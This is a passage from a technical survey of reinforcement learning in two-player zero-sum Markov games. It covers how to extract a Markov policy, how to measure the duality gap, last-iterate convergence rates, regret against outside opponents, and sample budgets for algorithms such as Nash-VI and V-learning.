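Averaging the old action probabilities in each state and keeping only the result gives a different policy with a different guarantee, although it would be much simpler. Yorulmaz and colleagues define playing a distribution over policies as drawing one policy and executing it for the whole episode. The table compares this with averaging for two pairs of max-player policies in the running example, with the two policies in each pair equally likely.

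| Pair of policies | Guarantee when the player draws one per episode | Guarantee when the player averages state by state |
|---|---|---|
| a1 in every state; a2 in every state | 0 | 1/3 |
| sound policy; flawed policy | 3/8 | 1/4 |

Averaging is better in the top row. A player who draws one policy per episode reveals it with the first action. After a1, the min-player knows that the next action is also a1 and plays b2, and after a2 it plays b1, so the payoff is 0. The average is the uniform policy, and its step 2 action does not depend on its step 1 action.

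In the bottom row, the sound policy plays a1 at step 1 and the equilibrium mix at step 2. The flawed policy plays a2 at step 1, the equilibrium mix in y, and always a1 in x, where the min-player can hold it to 0. But it reaches x only through (a2, b2), after collecting 1/2. Averaging brings the flaw into episodes that reach x through (a1, b1), with nothing collected. The average policy plays a1 in x with probability 3/4, and a min-player that plays b1 and then b2 in x holds it to 1/4.

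At every step, a certified policy redraws the past episode whose policy it plays, whereas a mixture by episode draws one only at the start. In both, the policy played later is correlated with the path so far, and the proof relies on this correlation.

### Getting a single Markov policy

Nash-VI avoids the problem because it recomputes its bounds for the current policies before each episode, so it can output the marginals from the episode with the smallest gap.

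Jin and colleagues obtain a Markov policy from V-learning by changing one line. The modified algorithm, monotonic V-learning, replaces the upper value V⁺ only when the new value is smaller, and the lower value V⁻ only when the new value is larger. In each state, the min-player's output policy is the weighted average of the policies it used there, up to the visit at which V⁺ last decreased. The max-player's output policy is the corresponding average up to the visit at which V⁻ last increased.

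Averaging the policies state by state is valid because the bounds never loosen. The old targets behind V⁺ at step h used earlier upper values of the states at step h + 1. Those values have not risen since, and by induction the final ones still bound what a best response earns against the min-player's final policy from step h + 1 onward. The old targets are therefore all valid when the min-player follows that final policy after step h. With the later play fixed, drawing one of several policies in a state is equivalent to averaging their action probabilities.

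Monotonic V-learning has the same sample bound as V-learning, and its output takes H·S·A numbers for a player with A actions. The players have to exchange information at the end, because each needs to know when the other's bound last improved. Self-play needs no separate exchange, because one procedure controls both players and can save the min-player's running average whenever V⁺ falls and the max-player's whenever V⁻ rises.

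The same rule might also fix ME-Nash-QL, the algorithm in *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, which outputs policies that may be newer than its bounds. In the earlier example where the min-player switches from b1 to b2, saving the min-player's policy each time V⁺ falls would keep b1 and make the bound valid in that state.

### Measuring the duality gap

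When the game is known, anyone can check a pair of Markov policies exactly. With μ fixed, the min-player faces a single-player problem, which Yorulmaz and colleagues call the induced Markov decision process. One backward pass gives the amount G that μ guarantees:

Gₕ(s) = min over b of Σₐ μ(a | s)·(rₕ(s, a, b) + Σ over s′ of Pₕ(s′ | s, a, b)·Gₕ₊₁(s′))

A second pass fixes ν and maximizes over the max-player's actions, which gives the highest value the max-player can achieve against ν. The duality gap is the difference between the values from the two passes at the start state.

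In this example policy pair, each player departs from its equilibrium mix in only one state. The max-player plays its two actions with equal probability in y, and the min-player plays b1 with probability 3/4 in x.

| State | Chance of a1 under μ | Best reply to μ | Payoff | Chance of b1 under ν | Best reply to ν | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1/2 | either | 1/2 | 3/4 | a1 | 3/4 |
| y | 1/2 | b2 | 1/6 | 1/4 | either | 1/4 |
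| start | 3/4 | b2 | 3/8 | 3/4 | a1 | 5/8 |

At the start state, for example, b2 leads to y when the max-player plays a1, and to x with a payoff of 1/2 when it plays a2. The min-player's expected loss from b2 is 3/4 × 1/6 + 1/4 × (1/2 + 1/2) = 3/8, compared with 5/12 from b1.

When the two flawed policies play each other, the max-player earns 7/16 on average, exactly the value of the game, so their average result would not reveal the flaws however many games they played. The max-player could earn 3/16 more by switching to its best reply, and the min-player could lose 1/16 less by switching to its own, so the duality gap is 1/4.

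If the game is unknown, the checker can freeze one policy and train a challenger against it, as Littman did. Any challenger that does better than the frozen policy's partner, however it was found, proves that the pair is not an equilibrium. But the frozen policy may be sound and its partner may have played badly against it. To show that the frozen policy itself is flawed, a challenger must hold it below the value of the game. A challenger's failure to do this is much weaker evidence that the policy is sound. For example, a challenger that always plays b1 concedes 1/2 to the μ in the table, which is more than 7/16, so μ would appear safe.

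To certify a policy as safe, the checker must train the challengers with a method guaranteed to come close to the best response. If each challenger is within δ of the best response, the duality gap is at most the measured difference plus 2δ, apart from measurement noise in the payoffs. Up to logarithmic factors, H³SB/ε² episodes suffice to find a reply to μ that is within ε of the best, and H³SA/ε² suffice for a reply to ν. The total is of the same order as the lower bound for learning an equilibrium. Checking a result therefore takes fewer episodes than finding an equilibrium by known methods, by a factor of about min(A, B) for Nash-VI and H² for V-learning.

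The check is harder for a certified policy because the opponent cannot see which episode the player has drawn. The best response depends on everything that can be inferred about the draw from the history, so a pass over the states no longer finds it. Bai and colleagues show that learning a best response to an arbitrary history-dependent policy is as hard as a problem that cryptographers believe has no efficient solution. A checker can still compute an upper bound on the opponent's best-response value by assuming that the opponent sees the draw, since the extra information can only help the opponent. The problem is then an ordinary single-player one with up to K times as many states.

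### When the policies in use converge

A learner whose policies were already good during learning would not need to extract one afterwards. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish four kinds of guarantee in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games…*. Average-iterate convergence means that the gap of the averaged policies goes to zero. Random-iterate convergence means that the average of the gaps goes to zero, and best-iterate convergence means that the smallest gap so far goes to zero. Last-iterate convergence is the strongest because it requires the gap of the current policies to go to zero.

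Standard no-regret learning does not have this property. For example, suppose both players in the matching game in state x use exponential weights with a learning rate of 1 and see the expected payoff of each of their actions after every round. The min-player starts with equal probability on each action, and the max-player starts slightly off equilibrium.

| Round | Chance of a1 | Chance of b1 | Gap of the current policies | Gap of the average policies |
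|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 12 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.07 |

Each player always moves towards its better action. When the max-player prefers a1, the min-player shifts towards b2. The max-player then shifts towards a2, the min-player towards b1, and the max-player back towards a1. In this game, these shifts take the two policies around the equilibrium, and because the steps are large, each circle is wider than the last. The averages stay close to even odds because the swings mostly cancel.

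A penalty for uneven play breaks the cycle. If both players multiply the logarithm of the ratio between their two probabilities by 0.8 before each update, then near the equilibrium the distance to it shrinks by about 6% per round. But the penalty also shifts the point to which play converges. In state y, it moves the max-player's probability of a1 from 1/4 to about 0.44, which lowers the player's guaranteed value from 0.25 to 0.19. The learner therefore has to weaken the penalty over time, slowly enough for the policies to keep up.

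Noise slows last-iterate convergence further. If the players of a matrix game see only their own payoffs, the best possible last-iterate rate after t rounds is t^(−1/3) in expectation and t^(−1/4) with high probability, while the average policies reach t^(−1/2). Players who also see each other's actions can converge faster than these last-iterate limits.

### Rates for unknown discounted games

In a stochastic game, the matrix at each state also changes as the players revise their estimates of later states. The known last-iterate results for unknown discounted games rely on the strong exploration assumption that, under every pair of stationary policies, the expected time to get from any state to any other is at most some number L.

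The running example violates this assumption, even if play returns to the start after every second step, because players who always choose a1 and b1 never reach y. The version with random transitions, in which each action pair leads to its usual state with probability 0.8 and to the other with probability 0.2, satisfies the assumption with L = 10.

*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) compares a new algorithm with three earlier ones, by Wei et al. (2021), Cai et al. (2023) and Zaiwei Chen et al. (2024). The last column of the table omits constants, logarithmic factors and dependence on the size of the game.

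| Method | Policies that the guarantee covers | Kind of guarantee | Gap after t samples | Samples for a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | final outer round | high probability | t^(−1/8) | 10⁸ |
| Zaiwei Chen and colleagues | final outer round | in expectation | t^(−1/8) | 10⁸ |
| Cai and colleagues | every round | high probability | about t^(−1/9) | about 10⁹ |
| Zhang | every round | high probability | t^(−1/4) | 10⁴ |

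The two methods with rate t^(−1/8) learn in nested or batched rounds, and their guarantee covers only the policies at the end of the last outer round. Both require the number of samples in advance to set their parameters. Wei and colleagues also need a bound on L, and Zaiwei Chen and colleagues also assume that play never falls into a fixed periodic pattern. Cai and colleagues' guarantee covers every round and does not require the number of samples in advance, but its rate is slightly slower.

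Zhang's algorithm, Adaptive Regularized TD Learning (ARTD), has the same feedback as that of Cai and colleagues. Each player sees the states, its own actions and its own payoffs. Both players keep a table W, where W(s) estimates the value of s multiplied by 1 − γ, so that it lies between 0 and 1. They also keep a running average z(s) for each state and a temperature τ, which sets the strength of the penalty. Learning proceeds in stretches called covers:

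1. Hold W and τ fixed until every state has supplied at least one transition.
2. On each visit to a state s during the cover, play an action, observe r and s′, and compute the target Y = (1 − γ)·r + γ·W(s′).
3. Treat Y − W(s) as the payoff of the action played, divide it by the action's probability, and use the result to update the policy for s, with a penalty whose strength depends on τ.
4. Move z(s) a small step towards Y.
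5. At the end of the cover, move each W(s) a smaller step towards z(s), treating any difference larger than τ as if it were τ. Then lower τ slightly.

The two players never communicate, but they compute identical copies of W, z and τ because they see the same states and each can work out r from its own payoff.

The penalty is a log barrier, the sum of the negative logs of the action probabilities. It grows without limit as any probability approaches zero, which helps ensure that every action is still played and stops the divided payoffs in step 3 from becoming too large. The algorithm also sets a minimum probability for each action.

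Zhang shows that the duality gap of the current policies is at most 2/(1 − γ)² times the sum of two errors. The first is the largest duality gap among the matrix games that W defines at the states. The second is the largest difference between W(s) and the value of the matrix game at s. The policy updates reduce the first error, and the updates of W reduce the second.

The value and policy updates disturb each other. When W changes, the matrix games that the policies are learning change too. In the method of Cai and colleagues, a single value table both averages out the noise and defines these games, so it has to change slowly, and the values take a long time to become accurate. ARTD averages out the noise in one table, z, and defines the games with another, W. The average z changes fast enough to follow the data, while W changes slowly enough for the policies to keep up. Waiting for a full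 cover also ensures that a rarely visited state gets at least one policy update before its matrix changes again.

The algorithm lowers the temperature τ more slowly while z is still far from W. When the error in W(s) is large, each cover moves W(s) one step toward its correct value, but that value can itself move by up to γ steps because the other entries are changing too. The error therefore shrinks by at least 1 − γ of a step per cover, and the schedule for τ is slow enough to allow for this.

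The rate of t^(−1/4) follows from the step sizes. A running average with step κ has noise of order √κ, so the algorithm makes κ of order τ² to keep the noise near τ. The policies must change more slowly than z, and W more slowly than the policies, so their steps are of order τ³ and τ⁴, respectively. At the end of each cover, τ falls by a fraction of order at most τ⁴. Each halving of τ therefore takes about 16 times as many covers as the previous one, and τ falls like the number of covers to the power −1/4. The duality gap is proportional to τ, and a cover lasts on the order of L + 1 samples.

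With the size of the game included, the bound on the gap is of order

(A + B)·(L + 1)^(1/4) / ((1 − γ)^(9/4)·t^(1/4))

up to logarithmic factors. The number of states appears only in the logarithms, but it also limits L from below. Play visits one state at a time, so the average time to reach the S states from any starting point is at least (S − 1)/2, and L cannot be smaller than that.

The bound is very large even for small games. For the random version of the running example with γ = 0.9, if we ignore constants and logarithms, the bound falls below 10, the largest possible gap, only after about 280 million samples, and it reaches 1 after 2.8 trillion. With a simulator, the corresponding formula for the plug-in method gives 12,000 samples for a gap of 1.

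## Playing against an opponent you do not control

Most of the guarantees so far require both players to follow the learning procedure. Against an outside opponent, the learner controls only the max-player and aims for a high total reward instead of an equilibrium. In each episode k, the learner commits to a policy μᵏ and the min-player commits to a policy νᵏ. The min-player may choose νᵏ using all earlier play and full knowledge of the game and the learner's algorithm. What counts as a high total reward depends on the benchmark.

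### Three benchmarks

External regret compares the learner with the best single policy in hindsight:

external regret = max over μ of Σₖ V(μ, νᵏ) − Σₖ V(μᵏ, νᵏ)

Nash-value regret compares the learner with the minimax value of the game:

Nash-value regret = Σₖ (V⋆ − V(μᵏ, νᵏ))

Despite the name, this is not the Nash regret of the earlier sections, which sums duality gaps.

*Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* introduces empirical Nash-value regret, which lies between the two. It replaces V⋆ with the value of a restricted game. At each state and step of this game, the min-player must choose one of the action distributions it used there in the K episodes. Shapley's recursion computes this value, with the minimum taken over those K distributions instead of all distributions.

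The table gives the three benchmarks per episode for the running example, against three min-players that use the same mix in every state.

| Min-player | Best policy in hindsight | Empirical Nash value | Nash value |
|---|---|---|---|
| b1 in every episode | 1 | 1 | 7/16 |
| b1 in odd episodes, even odds in even ones | 7/8 | 1/2 | 7/16 |
| b1 in odd episodes, b2 in even ones | 5/4 | 7/16 | 7/16 |

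In the last row, the best policy in hindsight plays a2 at step 1, then a1 in y and a2 in x. Against b1 it reaches y and earns 1. Against b2 it earns 1/2 at step 1, then reaches x and earns 1 more. A policy chosen in hindsight can exploit the fact that the state at step 2 depends on which policy the opponent is using. The empirical value does not reflect this advantage, because it is computed as if the restricted min-player could switch between b1 and b2 from one step to the next.

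Any bound on external regret also bounds empirical Nash-value regret, and any bound on empirical Nash-value regret also bounds Nash-value regret. The first implication holds because the max-player's optimal policy for the restricted game earns at least the empirical value against every νᵏ, so the best policy in hindsight earns at least that much on average. The second holds because the empirical value is at least V⋆, since taking options away from the min-player cannot hurt the max-player. The reverse implications fail. A learner that plays its equilibrium policy earns 7/16 in every row, so its Nash-value regret is zero, but in the first row its empirical and external regret are both 9/16 per episode. Empirical and external regret are always equal when the opponent never changes its policy.

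### Why low Nash-value regret does not give a safe policy

A max-player that always plays a1 has zero Nash-value regret against the min-player's equilibrium policy, although it guarantees nothing against other opponents.

As with posterior sampling, the regret can be negative, so gains in some episodes can hide poor play in others. *Decentralized model-free reinforcement learning in stochastic games with average-reward objective* (2023) points out that keeping this kind of regret low requires only a defence that works against the opponent being faced.

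Low Nash-value regret does yield a safe policy if each νᵏ is a best response to μᵏ. Each term of the sum is then the amount by which the guarantee of μᵏ falls short of V⋆, so a policy drawn at random from the K that the learner played has a small expected shortfall. *Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (Wei, Hong and Lu, 2017) uses this idea. If the opponent plays an optimistic best response to the learner, its algorithm finds a stationary policy within ε of the best guarantee, using a number of samples polynomial in 1/ε.

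### When the learner sees the opponent's actions

In self-play, a single optimistic table could leave the players stuck on (a1, b1) in state x, with b2 untried. A learner facing an outside opponent does not have this problem. If the min-player keeps choosing b1, the learner keeps earning 1, more than the true value of 1/2. If the min-player switches to b2, the learner earns 0 for a while but observes the missing entry and corrects its table.

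The same reasoning works in general. Suppose the learner plays the mixed strategy that solves its upper table Q⁺ as a zero-sum matrix game. According to Q⁺, this strategy earns at least V⁺, and so at least V⋆, whatever the opponent does. The learner can therefore earn less than V⋆ on average only when Q⁺ is too high for the action pairs the players choose, and each visit to such a pair lowers its entry in Q⁺.

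R-max (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) is an early algorithm of this kind. It guarantees near-optimal average reward in polynomial time, but this guarantee does not give a rate at which regret grows.

UCSG, the algorithm of Wei and colleagues, does have such rates. It applies to games without episodes, where the learner tries to maximize its average reward over an endless run against an arbitrary opponent. Its regret depends on the diameter D, which measures how long it takes to travel between states. *A Bayesian Learning Algorithm for Unknown Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2021) compares UCSG's two bounds. If every pair of stationary policies leads from any state to any other in finite expected time, the regret after T steps is, up to a factor for the number of actions, of order D·S·√T, where S is the number of states. If the learner only has some way to reach every state, whatever the opponent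 does, the bound grows like T^(2/3), because UCSG then approximates the endless game by a sequence of finite ones.

Xie and colleagues' online algorithm for episodic games needs no assumption about reachability, but it assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in d known features. *Almost Optimal Algorithms for Two-player Zero-Sum Linear Mixture Markov Games* (Chen, Zhou and Gu, 2021) gives its regret as order √(d³H³T). A game stored as a table needs d = SAB features, so the bound becomes √(H⁴S³A³B³K).

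*Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) adapts optimistic Nash Q-learning to this setting by keeping only the upper table. The adapted algorithm has Nash-value regret of order √(H⁵SABK) + H²SAB, up to logarithmic factors. The leading term is smaller than the one in Xie and colleagues' bound whenever SAB exceeds √H, as it does in almost any game.

### Why the best policy in hindsight is out of reach

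All of these bounds are for Nash-value regret or something close to it. Low external regret would be a stronger guarantee, but two constructions show why a learner cannot achieve it in general. The best response is hard to compute in one and hard to find from the data in the other.

**Parity with noise.** If the opponent always uses the same Markov policy, the learner faces a single-player problem and can learn a best response efficiently. Bai and colleagues show that this changes when the opponent's actions are correlated across steps. In their game, the min-player plays a random bit at each step, and the max-player decides whether to include it in a running parity. The state records this parity, which is 0 if the included bits contain an even number of ones and 1 otherwise. At the last step, the max-player earns 1 if the parity matches the min-player's final action.

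That final action is the parity of a secret subset of the positions, with some noise. Suppose it is correct 90% of the time. A max-player who includes exactly the secret positions earns 0.9 on average, and one who includes any other set earns 0.5, because two different parities of random bits agree half the time.

Finding the subset from such data is the problem of learning parity with noise. Without noise, the learner could solve a system of linear equations, but no one knows a polynomial-time method that handles noise, and the cryptographic conjecture mentioned earlier is that none exists. With 100 positions, a few hundred episodes would provide enough information to identify the right subset, but an exhaustive search would have to go through about 10³⁰ candidates.

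The same game also rules out efficient learning with low external regret, the obstacle that V-learning avoids. Once the min-player has drawn its bits for an episode, it plays a deterministic Markov policy. The result therefore holds even if the min-player ignores the learner and plays a Markov policy in every episode. Bai and colleagues credit this consequence to earlier work from 2019.

Tian and colleagues prove a stronger result for learners that cannot see the opponent's actions. Even with unlimited computing power, any such learner has external regret of order at least min(√(2^H·K), K) in some game. The game is a combination lock with only two states per step, two actions for the learner and four for the opponent. For H = 30, this lower bound grows linearly in K until about a billion episodes.

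The learner has to enter a fixed secret code of H bits. At each step, one of the two states is on the correct path and the other is a dead end that looks the same. From the correct state, the right action leads to the next correct state and the wrong action leads to a dead end, from which the learner cannot return. The opponent chooses anew in each episode which state is correct at each step, and the right action depends on both the code and the current state.

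Because the labels are random, the states the learner sees look like coin flips whatever it does. Its only useful feedback is the final reward, which is higher on average if it got every bit right. The problem is then as hard as finding the best arm of a bandit with 2^H arms, although one fixed Markov policy gets every bit right in every episode.

If the learner could see the opponent's actions, this lock would be easy to solve. The opponent uses different actions in correct states and in dead ends, so the learner would find out after each move whether that move was right. It could work out the code bit by bit in about 2H episodes.

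Seeing the opponent's actions does not always help this much. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies a learner that observes every action of an opponent that switches among L policies without reacting to the learner. The paper proves that in some game the regret after K episodes is at least of order √(K·(SA/L)^L), which equals √(K·A^H) when L = S = H. The √K guarantees for learners that see the opponent's actions still hold because they concern Nash-value regret.

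Neither the parity game nor the lock rules out low Nash-value regret. In the lock, for example, the opponent could always use actions that make the learner's choice irrelevant, so the value of the game does not include the reward for opening the lock.

### When the learner cannot see the opponent's actions

A learner that sees only states, rewards and its own actions cannot estimate a payoff matrix or the transition probabilities, however long it plays. V-learning does not need these estimates, but its self-play analysis does not hold against an opponent the learner does not control.

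In self-play, the rewards in V⁺ and V⁻ cancel. Against an outside opponent, there is no matching V⁻, so the proof has to compare V⁺ directly with what the learner earns. With the usual learning rate, the weights on each past target add up to 1 + 1/H. The extra 1/H, multiplied by a payoff as large as H, adds an error of up to 1 at every step, or H per episode. Over K episodes, this gives a bound of order HK, which is useless because it holds for any learner.

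Tian and colleagues therefore make the learner forget faster. They change the learning rate from (H + 1)/(H + t) to (GH + 1)/(GH + t) for some G of at least 1, which reduces the extra weight to 1/(GH). The averages then rest on fewer visits and are noisier, so the bonus has to grow by a factor of √G. The Nash-value regret is of order

√(G·H⁵SAK) + KH/G + H²S

up to logarithmic factors. When K is at least H³SA, the best G gives H²·(SA)^(1/3)·K^(2/3). This was the first sublinear bound for the setting.

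The bound does not depend on B, so it also applies to a learner facing several opponents, even though a Q-table that included their joint actions would be exponentially large. However, for H = 10, S = 1,000 and A = 10, the bound falls below the trivial limit of HK only after about ten million episodes.

A weak opponent does not make this bound any smaller, even if it plays the same policy in every episode. The learner then faces an ordinary single-player problem, for which √K external regret is possible. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, from February 2026, closes that gap with epoch V-learning. In each state, an epoch is 1 + η times as long as the one before it. The value estimate stays fixed during an epoch, and the bandit learner restarts when it ends. The empirical Nash-value regret, showing only the dependence on η, K and the opponent, is of order

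ηC + √(K/η)

where C measures how much the opponent's policies vary. Against a fixed opponent C is zero, and η = 1/H gives external regret of order √K. When C is as large as K, the best η gives K^(2/3) again.

The learner does not know C in advance, so the full algorithm restarts epoch V-learning with a new η whenever it finds evidence that the opponent is changing. It also detects abrupt switches. Its regret is of order min(√K + (CK)^(1/3), √(LK)), where L is the number of times the opponent switches policy. Over a million episodes with ten switches, √(LK) is about 3,200, compared with 10,000 for K^(2/3).

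### Why running averages lose K^(2/3)

Until November 2026 it was unknown whether any learner could achieve √K regret against every opponent. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proves that one can and explains why V-learning struggles. The paper uses losses, which the learner tries to minimize.

Their example has two steps. In every round the learner goes to the same state s at step 2, where it has only one action. The opponent sets the loss in s to 0 for the first K − K^(2/3) rounds and to 1 for the last K^(2/3). The learner estimates this loss with a running average and passes the estimate back to step 1.

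If K = 1,000,000, the loss is 1 in the last 10,000 rounds. After j of those rounds, the average loss is j/(990,000 + j), which never exceeds 1%. The estimates passed to step 1 over those rounds sum to about 50, while the learner loses 10,000. For general K, the estimates sum to at most K^(1/3), which is 100 here.

This mismatch causes regret when another action at step 1 leads to a safe state where the loss is always 0. The value of the game is then 0, but the feedback at step 1 gives the learner almost no reason to switch, so it keeps going to s.

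A shorter memory reduces the delay but adds noise. If the learner remembers only the last W visits, it can lose about W before it reacts to a change. It also has to relearn which actions are good every W rounds, and it loses about K/√W in total by doing so. The two losses are equal at W = K^(2/3), where each is K^(2/3), or 10,000 in the example.

Liu, Luo and colleagues derive a lower bound from this trade-off. For every fixed η up to 1/2, there is a two-step game in which epoch V-learning has expected Nash-value regret of at least K^(2/3)/192 against an opponent that switches policy at most once. The bound does not cover the full February algorithm, which changes η as it runs and has regret of order √K when the opponent switches once. That algorithm's worst-case guarantee is still K^(2/3), because an opponent can change its policy gradually or often.

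### Weighting whole value tables

The November algorithm does not estimate each state's value separately. It keeps a large collection of candidate tables, each of which predicts the remaining loss in every state after step 1. A candidate also has its own policy in every state, and a single weight that applies to the whole table. After an episode, the algorithm scores each step by the candidate's prediction error:

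score = loss at this step + predicted loss of the next state − predicted loss of this state

The prediction for the start state is fixed at 0. If one candidate supplies all the predictions, they cancel when the scores are summed, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum is then the loss the learner suffered in the episode.

In the two-step example, a candidate that predicts a loss of 0 in s has a score of 0 at step 1. When the opponent starts to cause losses, the candidate's score at step 2 is 1. A running average would also include that loss at step 2, but the loss would hardly affect the decision at step 1. Here both steps share the candidate's weight, so every loss in s counts against the candidate and the step 1 action it favours. The candidate built up no lead in the 990,000 early rounds, because the safe state also had a loss of 0 then.

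With many candidates, the predictions cancel only if roughly the same candidates supply them at the start and end of a move. Candidates that predict a low loss in s tend to favor moves that lead there, so their low predictions enter the scores at step 1. If the algorithm then gave all candidates their overall weights in s, the average prediction it subtracts could be higher, and the scores would omit part of the real loss.

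The algorithm therefore chooses separate mixing weights in every state. Putting all the weight on the candidate with the lowest prediction would prevent any missing loss, but if that candidate has a tiny overall weight, correcting for the difference between its overall weight and its weight in that state makes its scores very noisy. Before each episode, the algorithm chooses the mixing weights that minimise the missing loss plus a penalty for noise, under the worst possible transition probabilities. It uses the worst case because an unseen opponent could at any time take an action it has never used before.

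For a learning rate λ, this combined cost is at most of order SAλ per episode, in units of H. Learning which candidate and policies to follow costs of order HS/λ in total. The best λ balances the two over K episodes and gives empirical Nash-value regret of order

H^(3/2)·S·√(AK)

up to logarithmic factors, against any opponent. Here S counts the states of all steps together. The dependence on A and K is the best possible, and a factor of √(HS) separates the bound from the known lower bound.

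The better rate matters only after many episodes. For the two-step example with three states and two actions, the formula gives 12·√K, which is smaller than K^(2/3) only after about three million episodes. With S′ states at each step, the formula is smaller than that of Tian and colleagues once K exceeds about H³·S′⁴·A. For ten steps, 100 states per step and ten actions, this threshold is a trillion episodes.

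The algorithm is also far too slow to run, because the number of candidate tables grows exponentially with the number of states. Even the two-step example, with two states at step 2 and a million episodes, has about 10¹² candidate tables. It is an open question whether a polynomial-time algorithm can reach √K regret.

Appel and Kosoy had reached √K regret in 2025, but against an easier benchmark. This benchmark is the minimax value when the opponent sees the learner's current action before replying, as *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* explains. In the running example that value is 0, because the min-player can always choose a reply that gives the learner nothing, so a learner that never earned any reward would have no regret.

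### An opponent that adapts to the learner

External regret takes the opponent's policies as given and asks how another policy would have done against them. If the opponent reacts to the learner, it would have played differently against that other policy, and the comparison loses its meaning. Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore study policy regret. It compares the learner with the best policy it could have played in every episode, counting the replies that the opponent would have made to that policy:

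policy regret = max over μ of Σₖ V(μ, reply to μ played k times) − Σₖ V(μᵏ, reply to μ¹, …, μᵏ)

If the opponent always plays a best response to the learner's current policy, the best total the learner can achieve is K·V⋆, so policy regret equals Nash-value regret. In that case, the method of Tian and colleagues for learners that see the opponent's actions has policy regret of order √K.

Some opponents make low policy regret impossible. An opponent with unlimited memory can punish the learner for its first policy in every later episode, so the regret grows linearly with the number of episodes K. Limiting the opponent's memory does not guarantee low regret, because the lower bound of √(K·(SA/L)^L) applies even to an opponent with no memory.

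The difficulty remains even if the opponent follows a fixed rule that depends only on the learner's current policy. Seeing its reply to one policy may not help the learner predict its reply to another, so the learner may have to try every policy. The policy regret is then at least of order min(K, A^(HS)), where A^(HS) is the number of deterministic Markov policies. With ten steps, ten states and two actions, that number is 2¹⁰⁰.

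Nguyen-Tang and Arora avoid this barrier by assuming that the opponent is consistent, meaning that it replies in similar ways to similar policies. The learner can then use what it observes under one policy to learn about others. Against a consistent opponent that reacts by a fixed rule to the current policy, their algorithm has policy regret of order √(H⁵SA²BK) + H³S²AB, up to logarithmic factors. They also cover fixed rules that depend on the last several policies. The bound for these still grows as √K, but it is worse if play rarely reaches some states.

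## Choosing an algorithm and estimating its sample budget

The table below lists the proven bounds, in samples, for tabular methods, along with the access and memory each method needs and the kind of policy it outputs.

| Method | Access | Leading term | Burn-in | Memory | Output policies | Nash regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in method | simulator | H⁴SAB/ε² | H³SAB | S²ABH | Markov | does not apply |
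| Q-FTRL | simulator | H⁴S(A + B)/ε² | none | S(A + B)H | Markov | does not apply |
| Nash-VI | self-play | H⁴SAB/ε² | S³ABH⁴ | S²ABH | Markov | √(H²SABT) |
| VI-Zero | self-play, rewards not needed | H⁵SAB/ε² | S³ABH³ | S²ABH | Markov | none |
| Optimistic Nash Q-learning | self-play | H⁶SAB/ε² | none | SABT | mixtures of past policies | none |
| Stage-based Q-learning | self-play | H⁴SAB/ε² | S⁶A⁴B⁴H²⁸ | SA²B²H² | mixtures of past policies | none |
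| ME-Nash-QL | self-play | H⁴SAB/ε² | SABH¹⁰ | SABH | Markov | √(H²SABT) |
| V-learning | self-play, own actions and rewards only | H⁶S(A + B)/ε² | none | S(A + B)T | mixtures of past policies | none |
| Monotonic V-learning | as V-learning, with one exchange at the end | H⁶S(A + B)/ε² | none | S(A + B)H | Markov | none |
| Lower bound | any | H⁴S(A + B)/ε² | | | | |

Stage-based Q-learning is Feng and colleagues' method. The table omits VI-ULCB and VI-Explore because Nash-VI has better bounds than both. The entries for ME-Nash-QL depend on the proof step that does not match the algorithm, so the algorithm's output needs a separate check.

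### Four questions

If a simulator is available, the learner should use it. Chen and colleagues measure the error of the plug-in method's policies from the worst start state, whereas self-play bounds cover only the state where episodes begin. Q-FTRL's bound has a smaller leading term than the plug-in method's, but in the earlier 1,000-state example its extra logarithms multiply the bound by about 10,000. Each player would therefore need roughly 20,000 actions to choose from before Q-FTRL had the smaller proven bound. The plug-in method is also easier to implement, and its data can be reused if the rewards change.

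If the learner does not control both players, the self-play guarantees do not apply, and the realistic goal is to earn about the value of the game. The learner can use the one-table version of optimistic Nash Q-learning if it sees the opponent's actions, and V-learning with faster forgetting if it does not. The algorithm in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* has a better regret rate than this V-learning but is too slow to run.

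**How do A and B compare with H²?** In self-play, the main choice is between Nash-VI and V-learning. Including its second term, Nash-VI's bound is H³SAB/ε² · (1 + S·ε) episodes, while V-learning's is H⁵S(A + B)/ε². V-learning therefore has the smaller bound when

AB/(A + B) · (1 + S·ε) > H²

If ε is far below 1/S, the factor 1 + S·ε in Nash-VI's bound is close to 1, and V-learning has the smaller bound only if both players have more than about H² actions. At a larger ε, the S·ε term noticeably increases Nash-VI's bound, so V-learning can have the smaller bound with far fewer actions.

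Two other needs can matter more than this comparison. If the policies must perform well while the learner is still training, Nash-VI has a regret guarantee and V-learning does not. If the rewards are unknown or likely to change, VI-Zero collects data that can be used for many reward functions.

### A worked budget

In a game with 100 states, 10 actions per player and 20 steps, the total reward is at most 20, so ε = 1 is 5% of the range. The table gives the bounds for this game in episodes, without constant and logarithmic factors.

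| Method | First term, ε = 1 | Second term, ε = 1 | Whole bound, ε = 0.1 | Whole bound, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 1.6 × 10⁷ | | 1.6 × 10⁹ | 1.6 × 10¹¹ |
| Nash-VI | 8 × 10⁷ | 8 × 10⁹ | 8.8 × 10¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10¹² |
| VI-Zero | 1.6 × 10⁹ | 8 × 10⁹ | 2.4 × 10¹¹ | 1.7 × 10¹³ |
| V-learning | 6.4 × 10⁹ | | 6.4 × 10¹¹ | 6.4 × 10¹³ |
| Optimistic Nash Q-learning | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ | | 3.2 × 10¹² | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ |
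| ME-Nash-QL | 8 × 10⁷ | 6.4 × 10¹¹ | 6.4 × 10¹² | 6.5 × 10¹³ |

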